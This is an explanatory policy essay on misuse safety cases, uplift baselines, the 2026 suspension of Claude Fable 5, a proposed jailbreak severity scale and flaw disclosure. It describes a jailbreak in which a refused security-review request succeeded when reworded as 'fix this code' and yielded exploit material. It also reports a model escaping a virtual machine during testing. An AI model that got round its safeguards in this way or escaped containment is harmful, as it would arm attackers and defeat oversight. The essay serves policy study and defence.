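Once a model might help a novice, its developer has to show that safeguards prevent enough of the harm. One way is to write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes two kinds of safety case for misuse. A developer can argue that the model lacks the dangerous ability, or that the safeguards will keep people from using that ability.

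Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, work through the argument about safeguards for a hypothetical company. They define a novice as someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, and count an attempt only if the person spends more than two weeks on it. The expected harm per year is

a × D × p

where a is the number of attempts per year, D is the average harm if an attempt succeeds, and p is the average chance of success. The chance depends on how long people keep trying, so p is an average over both patient and impatient attackers. The model's uplift is the expected harm with the safeguarded model minus the expected harm if the company had never released it.

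To measure the safeguards, the company pays skilled testers to get answers to a set of harmful requests and records how long this takes. It then adds that time to the time a novice would need. For example, if safeguards make every task take three times as long, a novice gets as far in a year as someone with an unguarded model would in four months.

Suppose there are 100 attempts a year, and most people give up quickly:

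| Time before giving up | Attempts | Success without the model | Success with the model, no safeguards | Success with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 70 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 months | 25 | 0 | 0.1% | 0 |
| 12 months | 5 | 0.1% | 2% | 0.2% |
| Expected successes per year | | 0.005 | 0.125 | 0.01 |

If each success killed 1,000 people, the expected toll would be 5 deaths a year without the model, 125 with an unguarded model and 10 with a safeguarded one. The safeguards cut the uplift from 120 deaths to 5, mainly by getting people to give up, so all the remaining risk comes from the five who persist for a year.

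Account bans add further delay. Clymer and colleagues suggest that the company record when it would have banned its testers, since real bans would waste their time. A separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks. If a novice would lose five accounts and each replacement takes four days, bans add 20 days.

Clymer and colleagues also plan for the safeguards to fail. If someone publishes a universal jailbreak, the risk rises gradually towards that of an unguarded model, because a novice still needs months to use the answers. In one simulation, the risk took three months to pass the acceptable limit, which would give the company time to meet a commitment to fix the problem or restrict the model within one month. Until then, the company would keep paying testers to search for jailbreaks, including on black markets.

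This method helps show which assumptions matter, but its estimate of deaths is very uncertain because experts have to guess most of the inputs. Clymer and colleagues call their version a toy model. Its most doubtful assumption is probably that the number of attempts stays fixed. A model that makes weapons look achievable could attract people who would never have tried. If attempts tripled in the example above, the safeguarded model would lead to 30 expected deaths instead of 10, and its uplift would rise from 5 to 25.

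The method also works poorly when a few answers are enough to cause serious harm, or when the harm follows within days. Even if a company fixes a jailbreak within a month, users still have the answers they saved.

### The dispute over baselines

Uplift depends on what someone could do without the model, and people disagree about which tools to include in that baseline. Some people count only what a new model adds to everything already available. In 2024, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued that researchers should compare the risks of open-weight models with those of existing technology such as web search. Amazon's cyber threshold likewise counts only help beyond other publicly available research and tools.

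This is the right comparison for predicting what a single release will change. In the example above, suppose an equally capable open-weight model with no safeguards is already available. The expected toll is then 125 deaths a year whether or not the company releases its model, so withholding it would save nobody and deprive honest biologists of its help.

But the same reasoning can allow a long series of small increases. Suppose each new model makes a novice 20% more likely to succeed than the one before, and a company blocks a release only if the increase is above 25%. After ten releases, a novice is 1.2¹⁰ ≈ 6.2 times as likely to succeed, and the company has blocked none of them. Several companies can produce the same result if each uses the others' latest models as its baseline.

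Mowshowitz had this in mind when he wrote of Mythos 5.2 that "the frog continues to boil". He expects a sudden jump in ability with some future model and doubts that Anthropic's method would catch it in advance. The company relies heavily on comparisons between models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 concludes that the model did not advance beyond the company's most capable one. In July Anthropic described Opus 5 as no more capable overall than Fable 5, and in September it found only modest differences between Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1.

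Comparing a new model with one already tested is practical because full testing is slow and expensive, and a model that is no better probably doesn't need all of it again. The Frontier Model Forum suggests using a reference model in a similar way. The danger comes from replacing the reference model with each new release. Anthropic partly avoids this danger because CB-2 describes a fixed ability (replacing a leading specialist), but that helps only if the company can recognise the ability when it appears.

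OpenAI's 2021 baseline solves the problem more directly. Because the tools of 2021 will never improve, small increases in capability add up until they cross the threshold. A fixed baseline has the opposite weakness, because almost every model will eventually exceed it and the threshold will no longer separate dangerous releases from ordinary ones. Although the baseline is fixed, the safeguards OpenAI requires can still change, because it allows itself to relax them under certain conditions if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

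A company deciding whether to release a model needs to know how much the release would add to what novices can do, while a health agency deciding how much vaccine capacity to build needs to know the total. Developers could report both figures. Hong and colleagues blocked AI for their control group, so their trial measured the combined effect of the leading models, not the effect of any one. Measuring that too would have required a third group with the best open-weight model, and 153 people were already too few for two groups.

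## The 2026 withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 over a jailbreak

In June 2026, two AI models went off the market for more than two weeks. The US government acted because researchers at Amazon had got past the safeguards on one of them, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Anthropic objected that the researchers had obtained nothing they couldn't have got from weaker models.

### From release to return

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. It also gave Mythos 5, the less restricted version, to a few organisations in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive security work. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), its own staff, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and several private groups spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before the launch without finding a universal jailbreak.

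Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June. Lutnick required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either model inside or outside the United States. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone.

On 26 June the Commerce Department let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back on 1 July with a new filter. In return, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and report them, to work with the government on releasing current and future models, and to disclose malicious use. The department kept the right to reimpose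 the licence requirement, according to Baran's *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

### What the jailbreak produced

Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and co-wrote the international standards for disclosing software flaws, read the Amazon report at Anthropic's request. Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* gives her account. The researchers gave Fable 5 open-source code with publicly known flaws, and new code in which they had planted flaws, and asked it to review the code for security problems. It refused, but when they asked it to "fix this code", it did. Through several manual steps, they turned its output into scripts that test whether the repairs work.

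Moussouris considered this ordinary defensive work. But a list of repairs also shows where the flaws are, and a script that tests a repair often works by triggering the flaw, so someone could use it to attack an unrepaired copy. In one case, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the model produced code showing how to exploit a flaw.

Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Many less capable models, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. All the models it tested, even Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, could write the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the jailbreak had exposed no ability unique to Mythos and had only allowed a borderline activity, which the filters blocked as a precaution.

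After the model's return, Anthropic published a list of what those filters are supposed to do:

| Type of request | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Testing a network by breaking in, writing exploits, finding flaws that other models can't | Block until Anthropic can better verify who is asking |
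| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can find | Allow in general, but block many requests as a safety margin |
| Benign | Fixing known flaws, debugging, analysing logs | Allow |

Most of what the Amazon researchers obtained belongs in the bottom two rows. The exploit demonstration doesn't, because writing exploits is on the list of things Fable should refuse. The safeguards failed in that case, although an attacker could have got the same code from Haiku.

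Anthropic's published comparison covers only the flaws in Amazon's report, a limit that matters more than the company's obvious interest in the result. Weak models can match a strong one on easy flaws, so a test on easy flaws doesn't show what the same three words would get out of Fable if the code contained a flaw that only Fable could find. If the filters let Fable repair such a flaw, the repair would reveal it. Anthropic says it aims to block that kind of discovery, but the comparison doesn't test this.

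### The government's case

Lutnick wrote that military intelligence agencies in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee that the department had acted on its own evaluation of the risks. S&P Global (2026) reports that Kessler would neither confirm nor deny a *Wall Street Journal* story that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House, but said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call."

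David Sacks, who had recently left his post as White House AI czar, made a simpler argument, quoted in *Export Control for Fable and Mythos* (2026) on Michael Tsai's blog. Fable is Mythos with guardrails, so if the guardrails fail, people who shouldn't have Mythos's hacking abilities get them. Anthropic could not easily argue that those abilities were harmless, because it had warned about them itself and held Mythos back from wide release.

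Sacks's argument is sound if the guardrails fail completely, but most jailbreaks cause only a partial failure. Anthropic distinguishes minor jailbreaks, which reach only into the safety margin, from narrow ones, which bring out one specific harmful behaviour, and from universal ones. It classes every Fable jailbreak reported by the end of June as minor. A government could reasonably worry that a minor jailbreak is a sign that more serious ones will follow, but it would then need to test whether the technique goes further.

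If every jailbreak were grounds for withdrawal, no company could sell a capable model. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) describes a proof, published that same month by Apostol Vassilev of NIST, that no finite set of guardrails can stop every adversarial prompt. Anthropic had made the same objection in its 12 June statement, warning that such a standard would essentially halt all new releases by leading developers.

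The government's own experts don't seem to have helped its case. When a member of the committee asked Kessler who had analysed the risk, he named the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the Commerce Department that tests AI models. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers later tested both the original and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it.

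More than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the restrictions. Moussouris, who also signed, argued that the order kept a good tool from defenders without slowing attackers, who would have equally capable foreign or open-weight models within months. Kahn (2026), in *Fix this code*, reports that she found the jailbreak easy but thought Fable's value to defenders outweighed the risk. In *Anthropic's Fable and the State of AI* (Schneier on Security, 2026), Schneier similarly argues that the problem is the general growth in AI's abilities, which restricting one model cannot stop. Within weeks, the Chinese security company 360 announced a tool it described as equal to Mythos, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*.

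Some critics also doubted the government's motives. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the US military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put the company on a national security blacklist. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that this history made it hard to tell a safety measure from an attempt to crush a company the administration disliked.

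### Whether using a model counts as an export

The order's legal basis was weaker than its effect suggests. Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the department tell one company, privately and without warning, that it now needs a licence. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the regulation he cited concerns military intelligence users from particular countries, but his order covered foreign nationals of every country. He also relied on a 2018 law's power over emerging technologies, which the department had apparently never used.

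Giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it, but only if the company "releases" the technology. A Fable user gets answers to questions but never sees the model's parameters or source code. The department has previously treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. It could argue that foreign companies copy models through distillation, which means asking a model huge numbers of questions and training their own models on the answers. But the rules don't treat handing over a compiled program as this kind of export, even though an engineer can, with much effort, work out some of its source code, and distillation looks similar.

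Six days after the order, members of Congress questioned this use of export controls in a letter to the department (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June. The department lifted the controls a week later, which left companies without a clear answer about what it may do next time.

### The new filter

Anthropic's new filter blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but that figure covers only one technique and shows little about how the filter handles a different wording. Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour and that any attempt would make the model worse for defenders. She was too pessimistic about blocking the technique but right that a fix would make the model less useful, because Anthropic acknowledges that the filter also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding.

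When the filter blocks a request, the system sends it to Claude Opus 4.8. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.8 was one of the models that could identify the same flaws, so the filter probably took very little away from attackers. But the filter made Fable's behaviour match the rule Anthropic had announced, and it gave the government a change to cite when it lifted the order.

### Licensing in practice

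On 2 June, ten days before the withdrawal, President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. It called for a voluntary framework for developers to give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* highlights a clause stating that nothing in the order authorises "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting".

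After 12 June, AI developers' cooperation with the government became less voluntary. On 26 June, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of trusted partners at the government's request, but said this kind of access process shouldn't become the long-term default. In July, a congressman asked Kessler how the government could make the next developer cooperate. Kessler answered that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't follow the voluntary path.

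The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls it voluntary in name only, and in October the legal publication Lawfare also described it as a licensing system in practice. These descriptions seem right about the pressure on companies, since any developer considering refusing an informal request knows what happened to Anthropic.

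But developers don't get what a proper licence would give them, such as published criteria and a right of appeal. If Reuters' source is correct, Anthropic had gone through government testing and obtained approval, but still lost both models three days after launch. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases through a process set out in law. Kessler was less keen on new rules and told the committee he didn't think more regulation "equates to more national security".

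### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

The two sides talked past each other partly because they had no agreed way to describe how bad a jailbreak is. In early July, Anthropic published a draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The scale has five levels: 0 (informational), 1 (low), 2 (medium), 3 (high) and 4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below it.

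An assessor scores a jailbreak on four measures:

| Measure | Scores low if | Scores high if |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Widely available tools can do the same | It produces expert-level work or makes experts much faster |
| Breadth | It works on only one vulnerability | It works on many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | It needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
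| Discoverability | It takes months of specialist work to find, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is public or very easy to find |

Call the four scores G, B, E and D. The rule is then

If G = 0, the level is 0.
If G > 0, the level is at least band(G + B + E + D)

where "band" converts the total into a level. Assessors may raise the level if they think the total understates the danger, for example because nobody can fix the problem soon, but they may not lower it. The scale mostly adds, like the scores Anthropic gives to banned accounts, but a zero for capability gain wipes out everything else, as it would if the scores were multiplied.

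Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used free software that let attackers take over servers. If someone had jailbroken a model in December 2021 and got it to find Log4Shell before anyone else knew of it, G would be high, because no other tool could have found the flaw, and the assessor would add up all four scores. The assessor could also raise the result, which Anthropic allows for a new critical flaw in common software. If a jailbroken model found the same flaw in an old program today, G would be 0, because every security scanner already detects it, and the jailbreak would rate CJS-0, however broad, easy or well known it was.

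Mitchell (2026) reports two simpler examples in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*. A publicly shared prompt that turns off a model's safeguards across many kinds of attack rates CJS-4, while a prompt that produces a database attack found in common tutorials rates CJS-0.

If Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is right, the "fix this code" jailbreak would also have a capability gain of zero or close to it. It would then probably rate CJS-0, even though it led to the first export-control order of its kind. That result is convenient for Anthropic, which created the scale, but the reasoning is hard to fault as long as Fable wouldn't have done more than the weaker models with harder code.

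### How the scale treats attackers without skill

Ease of weaponisation is roughly how easy a jailbreak is to reuse, and discoverability combines how hard it is to find with whether anyone has shared it. Both can change overnight. Once someone posts a jailbreak online, it gets the full score for discoverability. If someone also writes a program that applies it, or an AI model can do so from a description, it should get close to the full score for ease of weaponisation.

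Suppose for simplicity that each measure runs from 0 to 4. Suppose also that an expert finds a powerful jailbreak and tells only the company, while a much weaker one is already circulating on social media.

| | G | B | E | D | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powerful jailbreak, kept secret | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| Weak trick, already public | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 10 |
| Powerful jailbreak, after someone publishes it with a tool | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 15 |

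At first the weak trick looks more urgent, although the other jailbreak would do far more harm if it leaked. After the leak, both jailbreaks get 4 for ease and 4 for discoverability, which adds 8 points to each, so only capability gain and breadth still distinguish them.

A company should therefore rescore a jailbreak when someone publishes it, and again when someone releases a tool that applies it. It would also be sensible to record a second score from the start, with ease and discoverability at their maximum, to show how bad a leak would be. Scores should also fall as other models catch up, because the capability gain shrinks. Anthropic's Log4Shell example already treats severity as dependent on the date.

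Ease of weaponisation could remain useful if it measured something other than the user's skill with AI models. Even when a program does all the prompting, one jailbreak may work every time while another fails fifty times and gets the user banned. The criterion could still distinguish them by measuring the price of each success and the number of failures the company can notice.

Help for novices is harder to score, and two careful assessors could disagree about it. Anthropic scores a jailbreak higher if the model's output speeds up experts than if it only helps novices. The low-skilled attacker who breached 14 companies did things that experts could already do, so a jailbreak that gave only that kind of help might score low. But Mitchell reports that a jailbreak can also count as severe if it materially reduces the expertise, time or resources an attack requires, and the same jailbreak would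 score higher by that test.

They could also disagree about the baseline, because free hacking tools count as something an attacker already has, even if a novice can't use them. It would be clearer to score capability gain separately for experts and novices, and base the response on the higher score. This would probably have changed nothing in the Fable case, because a novice could have asked Haiku.

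### What CVSS can teach

Security teams already know the risk of relying too heavily on a severity score. Many organisations used CVSS scores to decide which software flaws to fix first, although attackers exploit only a small share of published flaws. Resilient Cyber cites research which found that choosing flaws to fix by CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing them at random.

A newer system, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a given flaw in the next 30 days. Organisations that use it can reportedly cover the same risk with an eighth of the repair work. But EPSS doesn't account for the harm a flaw could do to a particular organisation, so the same flaw gets the same score in the clinic's patient database and in an unused test machine. In 2026 CISA stopped setting federal repair deadlines by CVSS score and adopted a method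 that accounts for such circumstances, including whether attackers are already using the flaw.

The jailbreak scale has similar gaps. A jailbreak can get the same score whether it works on a customer service chatbot or on an agent that controls a company's servers, although the second could do far more damage. Resilient Cyber also objects that AI companies would maintain the scale used to judge their own products, and would prefer OWASP or another independent body to run it. The objection is a good one, even though Resilient Cyber's writer helped found OWASP's rival scoring project.

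AI companies can search their own records for a jailbreak, an advantage over makers of software that runs on customers' own computers, who usually can't see who is attacking it. Anthropic keeps Fable users' data for 30 days for this purpose. It could count the accounts that had tried a newly reported jailbreak and add that number to the severity score, which would give it direct evidence of exploitation instead of a forecast. This wouldn't work for open-weight models that people run themselves.

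Anthropic also started a programme on HackerOne, a service companies use to collect reports of flaws, where researchers can submit possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. It promised that a team would monitor the most important reporting channels around the clock, and that it would start on countermeasures immediately after confirming a jailbreak of the most severe class. It also promised to tell the government about significant jailbreaks and to share its new safeguards for independent testing.

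By early December 2026, no company appeared to have published a revised version of the scale or used it publicly to score a newly reported jailbreak. Amazon's report would make a good first test. Anthropic, Amazon and CAISI could each score it separately. If their levels differed, they would learn which of the four measures they disagreed about.

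## Disclosing flaws that anyone can exploit

An AI company can use a severity score to decide how fast to deal with a jailbreak once someone has reported it. People who find flaws in ordinary software have argued for decades about whom to tell and when. Most of the rules they settled on give the software's maker time to prepare a fix, which works best when few people can turn news of a flaw into an attack.

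### Why people publish flaws

Makers tend to fix flaws the public knows about, as some large websites did after Firesheep. Publication also lets customers protect themselves before a fix exists, for example by switching off the affected feature. If attackers already know about the flaw, secrecy only keeps it from the people at risk. But publication also informs attackers who didn't know.

Under full disclosure, the finder publishes every detail at once, often with a working exploit. In coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the maker first and publishes after a fix or an agreed delay. *The CERT® Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* describes coordinated disclosure as repeatedly asking what to do with the information and who else to tell, until there is nothing more to do and no one else to tell.

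CERT/CC has coordinated such reports since 1988. In October 2000, CERT/CC (2000) announced that it would publish the flaws reported to it after 45 days, whether or not the maker had fixed them. Government Technology reported at the time that CERT/CC would still hold back exploits. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* still sets a 45-day limit, but CERT/CC will probably publish sooner if attackers are already using the flaw, and later if the fix means changing a technical standard. It thinks 45 days is already tough for a large organisation, but warns that researchers who see no responsible way to publish often go public on their own to force the maker to act.

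Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives makers longer. Its current terms are in Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy*:

| Situation | When Project Zero publishes the details |
|---|---|
| Maker releases a fix within 90 days | 30 days after the fix |
| Maker needs up to 14 more days and gets an extension | Day 120 |
| No fix and no extension | Day 90 |
| Attackers are already using the flaw | 30 days after a fix released within 7 days, otherwise day 7 (a 3-day extension is possible) |

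If a maker fixes a flaw on day 47, Project Zero publishes the details on day 77 to give users 30 days to install the update.

### The time an attacker needs

These rules assume that it takes time and skill to turn a notice or a patch into an exploit. CERT/CC's policy of describing a flaw but withholding the exploit makes sense only if most attackers can't write the exploit from the description. Project Zero's 30 days help only if attackers can't already get what they need from the patch.

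The assumption about patches was never quite true. A patch changes the faulty part of a program, so a specialist can find the flaw by comparing the old version with the new one. But few people could do this, and many of them spent their time on other work, so users usually had some time to install the patch. The Slammer worm, which disrupted networks around the world in January 2003, used a flaw that Microsoft had fixed six months earlier.

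AI models can now do much of the specialist's work. In August 2026 the security company Trail of Bits described asking GPT-5.6-Cyber, a restricted OpenAI model, to escape from a virtual machine (a sealed-off computer simulated in software). The model escaped three times, according to the disclosure-policy newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026). The first time, it wrote its own exploit for a recently disclosed flaw, because nobody had published one. The second time, it combined a known flaw with one that programmers had publicly fixed but never listed as a security problem.

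That second option is especially hard for open-source projects, whose programmers make their changes in public. They have often fixed flaws quietly, hoping that nobody would recognise the change as a security fix until users had installed it. Someone with an AI model can check every change to see whether it fixes a security flaw. Schneier (2026) concluded in September that the time users have to install a patch had shrunk to "immediately", because attackers can use AI to work out an exploit as soon as the patch appears.

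This was already causing trouble in May 2026. Hyunwoo Kim had found two flaws in Linux that together let any user of a machine take full control of it. Kim reported them, submitted fixes publicly, and on 7 May agreed with the organisations that distribute Linux to keep the details secret for five more days. Within hours, an unconnected person published how to exploit one of the flaws. Kim consulted the distributors and then published everything, including a working exploit, before any of them had an update ready. Microsoft saw a limited number of attacks within a day.

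### What the measurements show

Estimates of how quickly attackers exploit new flaws vary widely. For 2025, SC Media cites an average of 44 days from the security company Flashpoint and five days from Cybermindr. Mandiant, Google's incident response business, estimates that exploitation that year began on average seven days before the patch was released (Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*).

The average can be negative because attackers sometimes exploit a flaw long before the software's maker knows about it. Suppose attackers exploit nine flaws five days after their patches and a tenth 115 days before its patch. The average is (9 × 5 − 115) / 10 = −7 days, although users had five days to install nine of the ten patches. Mandiant's figure is therefore good evidence that secret exploits are common, but it is a poor measure of how long users typically have to install a patch before attacks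 begin.

The security company Rapid7 measured the time from a flaw's publication to its appearance on CISA's list of flaws that attackers are known to have used. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Enabled Adversaries Compress Time-to-Exploit Following Vulnerability Disclosure* (2026) reports that the median, which is more useful here than the mean, fell from 8.5 days to 5 in 2025. The mean fell from 61 days to 28.5. The number of newly disclosed serious flaws that attackers were confirmed to have exploited rose from 71 to 146, according to Rapid7 (2026). CISA adds a flaw only after someone has noticed an attack, so the true times are shorter. But the figures leave out the great majority of flaws, which nobody exploits.

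It isn't clear how much of this was due to AI. Rapid7 blames AI and automation, while Kutscher writes that Mandiant does not consider 2025 the year breaches became the direct result of AI. Mandiant is probably right about 2025, since most agents that can write an exploit on demand came later. The evidence for 2026 is more alarming but consists mainly of demonstrations and single cases. Some claims also confuse different intervals. The Internet Governance Project's *Defending Cyberspace* (2026) refers to "mere seconds" because a model can produce an exploit as it discovers the flaw. That is the time from discovery to exploit, which a publication deadline does not lengthen.

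### When eleven people find the same flaw

A 90-day deadline also assumes that nobody else will find the flaw in the meantime. In late April 2026, a researcher reported that customers of an online shop could mark purchases as paid without paying. The company replied that it had known since March, and that ten people had reported the flaw before him. Many of them had probably used similar AI tools, which are also available to attackers.

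We can estimate the danger with a simple model. If hostile finders turn up at random at an average rate of r a day, the chance that at least one has found the flaw after T days is

1 − e^(−rT)

If ten other people find the flaw in six weeks, that is an average of 0.238 finders a day. If one finder in twenty is hostile, the rate of hostile finders is r = 0.0119 a day. The table compares this flaw with one that only one other person would find in a year.

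| Days kept secret | One other finder a year | Ten other finders in six weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.1% | 8% |
| 14 | 0.2% | 15% |
| 45 | 0.6% | 41% |
| 90 | 1.2% | 66% |

The share of hostile finders is a guess, and the shop's flaw was easy to find. A subtle flaw in an operating system would have fewer finders. Still, the table shows why staying silent about a flaw for 90 days once carried little risk but may now be quite dangerous.

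A shorter deadline can also harm users, because publishing a flaw before a fix exists makes it available to everyone. As of 3 November, Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* listed 57 flaws reported and fixed in 2026. The median fix took 42 days. Makers fixed 54 of the flaws within 90 days, 29 within 45 and 8 within 14. With a 14-day deadline, Project Zero would have published the other 49 before users could install a fix, unless the makers had worked faster.

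Some flaws would have been fixed quickly without a deadline. The five Linux kernel flaws on the list took at most 31 days to fix, and volunteers fixed all four flaws in FreeType, software for displaying fonts, within four days. But deadlines don't always work. Six flaws had passed theirs without a fix, five of them in Google's own Android and Pixel products. Users also have to wait for a fix to reach their devices, and for 46 of the 57 flaws, Project Zero doesn't know when the first user's device received it.

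### Proposals to change the deadlines

In *Responsible Disclosure in the Age of AI*, Melissa Hathaway, a former White House cybersecurity official, argues that disclosure can no longer be reactive and fragmented. She wants governments, software makers, infrastructure operators and emergency services to coordinate repairs, install patches on a large scale and invest in tools that repair software automatically, before adversaries exploit the flaws that AI is finding. Schneier (2026) reprints her abstract in *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI*.

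She names no new deadline in her abstract, and repairs do seem to be the tighter constraint. According to Luta Security, the overwhelming majority of flaws that attackers exploit already have a patch that the victims haven't installed. The company expects the backlogs in both writing and installing patches to grow as more capable models spread. Ollie Whitehouse of the UK's NCSC expects a "patch wave", a rush of updates for old flaws that AI has found (Computer Weekly). Requiring makers to produce updates faster won't make a hospital safer if it already struggles to install one a month.

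Others want to drop the delay for some flaws. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, posted to a public mailing list for open-source security, Bachmeyer (2026) argues that maintainers should treat any flaw found with a publicly available AI model as already public, because they can't know who else has used the same tool. Bachmeyer says they should refuse an embargo (an agreed period of secrecy) and fix the flaw in the open, which is quicker. Linux kernel and DNS server maintainers facing large numbers of AI-generated reports seem to have reached similar conclusions.

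ROI AI (2026), replying in the same thread, accepts working on a fix in public but calls it careless to publish the full report. ROI AI uses AI models to look for engineers who explain flaws publicly, and finds this very effective. A criminal could do the same. But leaving out the explanation gains less time than it used to, since GPT-5.6-Cyber worked out an attack from an unlabelled fix.

Dahlman (2026) points out that the list already limits secrecy to 14 days. He was responding to a different concern, that a maintainer who asks a chatbot for help might leak a secret flaw to later users because AI companies train models on what users type. Training and releasing a model takes much longer than two weeks, so the embargo should end before such a leak could matter.

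Governments have concentrated on the later stages. According to a Reuters report carried by Insurance Journal (2026) in May, US officials were considering giving federal agencies three days to fix flaws that attackers were known to be using, down from a recent default of about two weeks. In the European Union, makers have had to report such flaws to the authorities since 11 September 2026 (*Policy Pulse*), with a first warning due within 24 hours. The authorities learn of the flaw quickly without it being made public, but only after somebody notices an attack.

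Critics of long secrecy reply that it protects makers more than users. During an embargo, the maker avoids bad publicity while customers keep using a product they might have switched off. Clive Robinson, commenting under Schneier's post, objected to blaming AI at all, because makers chose for decades to sell flawed software and fix it later. I think who can act matters more than who is to blame. Even a vague early warning is valuable if customers can turn off the affected feature, but it mostly helps attackers when the flaw is in something customers can't do without, such as a ventilator's operating system.

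### Why jailbreaks fit the rules badly

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, noted before the current generation of models that flaws in machine learning are often hard to pinpoint but can be easy to exploit. For example, anyone can paste in a jailbreak prompt, even though nobody can trace the flaw it exploits to a faulty line of code.

A report of a jailbreak may therefore be the exploit itself. Someone can warn the clinic that its booking form passes text to the database without providing a script that steals the patient list. But an AI company needs the prompt to check a jailbreak, and an attacker who sees the report can use the same prompt. CERT/CC's old distinction between describing a flaw and supplying an exploit mostly doesn't apply to jailbreaks.

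One jailbreak can also work on several companies' models. If the finder tells one company and publishes once that company has fixed its model, users of the other models become targets. Software makers faced a similar problem in 2008, when Dan Kaminsky found a flaw in the system that translates website names into network addresses, which affected products from many makers. The makers prepared patches in secret and released them on the same day in July, but details of the flaw leaked within two weeks. With jailbreaks, knowing which companies to include is harder, because the finder would have to test every model.

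A fix may be only partial, because a company can block one wording and a slightly different one may still get through. Google has said that disclosure programmes aren't the right solution for jailbreaks because fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines. Rich Barton-Cooper of the research programme MATS and Adam Gleave of FAR.AI dispute this in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026), since some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks using only a few examples. Both positions are partly right, because a company can often do something useful within days without removing the weakness.

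Jailbreaks are in one respect easier to deal with than software flaws. When a company runs the model itself, users have nothing to install and attackers get no patch to study. There is therefore little reason to delay disclosure long after the fix, provided that the fix is thorough and other affected companies have fixed their models too.

None of this helps once a company has released a model's weights. In August 2025 OpenAI released its open-weight GPT-OSS models along with a $500,000 contest for finding new risks. A well-known jailbreaker called Pliny the Liberator posted a jailbreak publicly instead of submitting it privately, according to Dataconomy's *New OpenAI models are jailbreaked on day 1* (2025). OpenAI could learn from it for later models but couldn't change the copies people already had.

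Some hardware has flaws that last just as long. TechSpot's *The first unpatchable iPhone exploit in six years* (2026) describes a published exploit for a flaw in iPhone chips that no software update can remove. But an iPhone's owner is the potential victim and has a reason to replace the phone, whereas the person holding a flawed copy of an open-weight model may be an attacker who wants to keep the flaw.

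### Where someone can report a jailbreak

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, examined the policies of 264 companies that sell AI products. They found no public channel for reporting any kind of flaw at 96 companies (36%). About 40% paid for valid reports. Only 48 companies (18%) mentioned AI-specific flaws, though the share was 48% among companies that make the models.

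What the policies accept varies with the type of flaw:

| Type of flaw | Accepted |
|---|---|
| Copying a model by questioning it | 90% |
| Inputs altered to make a model misjudge them | 80% |
| Prompt injection | 71% |
| Harmful or unsafe output | 45% |
| Jailbreaks | 27% |
| Made-up answers | 17% |

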